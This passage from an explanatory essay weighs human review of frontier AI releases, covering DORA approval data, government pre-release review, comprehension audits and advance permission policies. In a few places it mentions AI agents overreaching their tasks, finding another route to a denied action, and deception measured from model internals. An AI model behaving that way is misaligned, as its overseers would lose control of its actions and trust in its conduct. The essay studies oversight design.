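This kind of fatigue is less of a problem for releases, because a lab makes at most a few such decisions a month. Commercial pressure may be a bigger problem. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review of financial firms that used change advisory boards, committees that approve major changes to live systems. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they examined, and at some firms the board rejected nothing in 2019. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, since staff may have brought it only well-prepared changes, but outsiders have little reason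 to think a board would refuse a change if it never has.

A single signature can also hide how weak the evidence is. Suppose a safety argument depends on eight claims all being true, and the reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the argument has about a 66% chance of being right (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). The signature would look the same if the chance were 99%. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was low but found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, and a plain "approved" would not have shown that difference. To avoid this, a lab could publish how confident the reviewers were, what they disagreed about and what would have changed their minds.

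### What DORA found about outside approval

The most widely cited evidence that formal approval doesn't work comes from ordinary software. *State of DevOps 2019* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) tested two kinds of approval process. The report comes from DORA, a research programme, now at Google Cloud, that surveys people who build and run software. By then, the series had gathered data from more than 31,000 professionals over six years. The report uses cluster analysis to group respondents with similar answers into low, medium, high and elite performers at delivering software.

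In the formal process, a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, had to approve significant changes. Respondents whose organisations used this process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause trouble in production. More approvals were associated with slower delivery and with larger, less frequent batches of changes, which are riskier. Respondents who had a clear approval process and understood its steps were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers.

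Earlier surveys supported the same conclusion. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* cites the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which used DORA's data from 2014 to 2017 and found no correlation between external approval and the change fail rate.

These are survey results, so they can't show that the boards caused the poor performance. A company may set up a board because its changes keep failing, which would make boards look worse than they are and might hide some benefit.

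The findings also don't transfer easily to frontier models. The change fail rate mostly reflects common failures that a team can repair, while a release review is meant to prevent rare disasters. A board that did nothing about ordinary bugs but stopped one catastrophe in ten years would look useless in DORA's data. The result about batches may transfer better, because if each release needs months of approval, a lab might save up its improvements for one release, and reviewers would have to judge a bigger jump in ability.

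DORA still recommends that another member of the team review each change, with automated tests to catch faults early. Its *Streamlining change approval* calls it a mistake to put every change through the same process, because reviewers then have less time for the risky ones. It recommends that approval boards advise on major business decisions, such as whether to launch sooner at greater risk, instead of checking individual changes. A model release looks much more like one of those decisions than like a routine code change.

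In the June and July 2025 survey for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 30% of respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code. Google Cloud (2025) reports that AI adoption was still associated with less stable software delivery. It attributes this to a greater volume of changes, which causes instability unless a team has strong automated tests and fast feedback. This doesn't change DORA's 2019 result on outside approval, but it is a warning to any firm that removes its reviewers before its tests are good enough.

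### Delay, and rivals who don't wait

Even a good review takes time, and people can be harmed while they wait. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, but adds that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness. A model that finds security flaws can help software makers fix them before criminals get a similar model. The loss from review, c, should therefore include attacks that an earlier release would have prevented, as well as lost sales. A lab can reduce this loss by giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

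Delay is worse when nobody knows what would end it. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which labs give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the White House plans to keep the framework secret. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that this nominally voluntary programme is really a licensing system with no known requirements, so the government will refuse every request to release a model until it has a standard.

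The first refusals didn't last. Anthropic's models came back after 19 days, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks, but nobody could have planned for those dates. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but wants published thresholds and fixed time limits. Officials could keep their test details secret while telling labs which abilities will trigger a review. These objections are to a badly run review, and a lab's internal review could have the same faults.

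Competition weakens the case for review in another way, because a rival's model may cause the same harm even if the lab holds its own model back. In the invented example, review prevents $25 million of harm on average and costs $10 million. If a rival's model would have caused the same harm four times out of five, review prevents only $5 million of harm on average, which is less than it costs.

This reasoning is valid, but if every lab reasons this way, none will review properly, even though they might all prefer that everyone did. Common standards could solve this problem by letting developers be careful without losing ground to rivals. OpenAI makes this argument in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

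### Testing whether people understand the work

Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, directly address the objection that approval is a formality. They test what staff understand, while most other audits examine the model or the lab's procedures.

Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a lab trains its models, and study it before telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes, and staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to generate answers.

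For each important aspect, somebody in the group must be able to answer questions about it, but no single person has to know everything. The group must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and the reasons for its choices, and it must know the results well. Staff don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the lab must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the staff fix the problem. After repeated failures, the responsible team would lose its authority to release anything, and the lab would have to roll back affected releases. Staff can appeal, and the lab may not punish individuals for a bad result.

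Auditors couldn't examine everything, so Bodkin and colleagues propose five kinds of metric to help them decide where to look:

- **Specification:** how concretely people describe the work they want.
- **Interaction depth:** how much they question and redirect the agents.
- **Inspection:** how often and for how long they look at the output.
- **Documentation:** how complete and accurate it is, and how much of it people revise.
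- **Review:** how often and how quickly people review agents' code, and how much they comment.

A worrying measurement is only a reason to look more closely. For example, the fall in review comments on open-source projects doesn't prove that the people working on them understand less.

A small random sample can reveal a widespread problem. If staff would fail a quarter of all audits, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If staff would fail only 5%, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

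No frontier lab has tried any of this. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, with no binding consequences. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's, not counting initial training and set-up. That is little time for a large lab. But if the pilot found few gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy.

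The audits would cover only the people who built the work, so a chief executive could approve a model for release without taking one. Staff would also not have to explain the model's inner workings, so a team could pass with full marks and still be surprised by what the model does.

### Approving a whole class of changes in advance

One reply to reviewer fatigue is to approve narrow classes of change in advance and save people's attention for the rest. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission should also depend on whether an action is reversible, since two actions of the same type can differ greatly in risk.

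Good rules are hard to write. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with agents that sometimes tried to go beyond their task. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than those who approved actions one at a time, and 19 points less than those who used an automatic mode. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the 25-point estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points). Approving each action was also unreliable, because participants who did so let through 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

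A specialist team with months to refine its rules would probably do better than people writing rules for an experiment, but it would still have to predict what an agent might try. Agents have sometimes taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone intended. *Let the Agent Do It?* also asks what it means to deny an action if the agent can find another way to get the same result.

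Advance approval works best for changes that already meet the conditions for an unattended rollout, such as a wording change behind a feature flag. Like the FDA's change control plans, it might cover small updates to a released model, but it could hardly cover a new frontier model.

### Which reasons would survive better tests

Better tests would weaken the argument that tests miss important dangers. They would also help catch faults that a model shares with its successor, provided the tests didn't depend on either model's judgement. For example, if researchers could measure deception directly from a model's internal workings, it would matter less which model did the grading.

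Good enough tests could make irreversible harm too unlikely to justify a separate human review. If the chance of the $50 billion disaster fell to one in a million, halving it would save only $25,000 on average. A lab would need very strong evidence to believe such a number, and current tests are nowhere near providing it.

Even if tests were perfect, someone would have to choose how much risk is acceptable and answer for the decision. Suppose a test could establish that a model had exactly a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing many deaths, and a good chance of speeding up the search for new medicines. Somebody would still have to decide whether to take that risk on behalf of the people who might die. They could decide once, by publishing a limit and letting software apply it to every release, but they would still have to defend the limit to those people.
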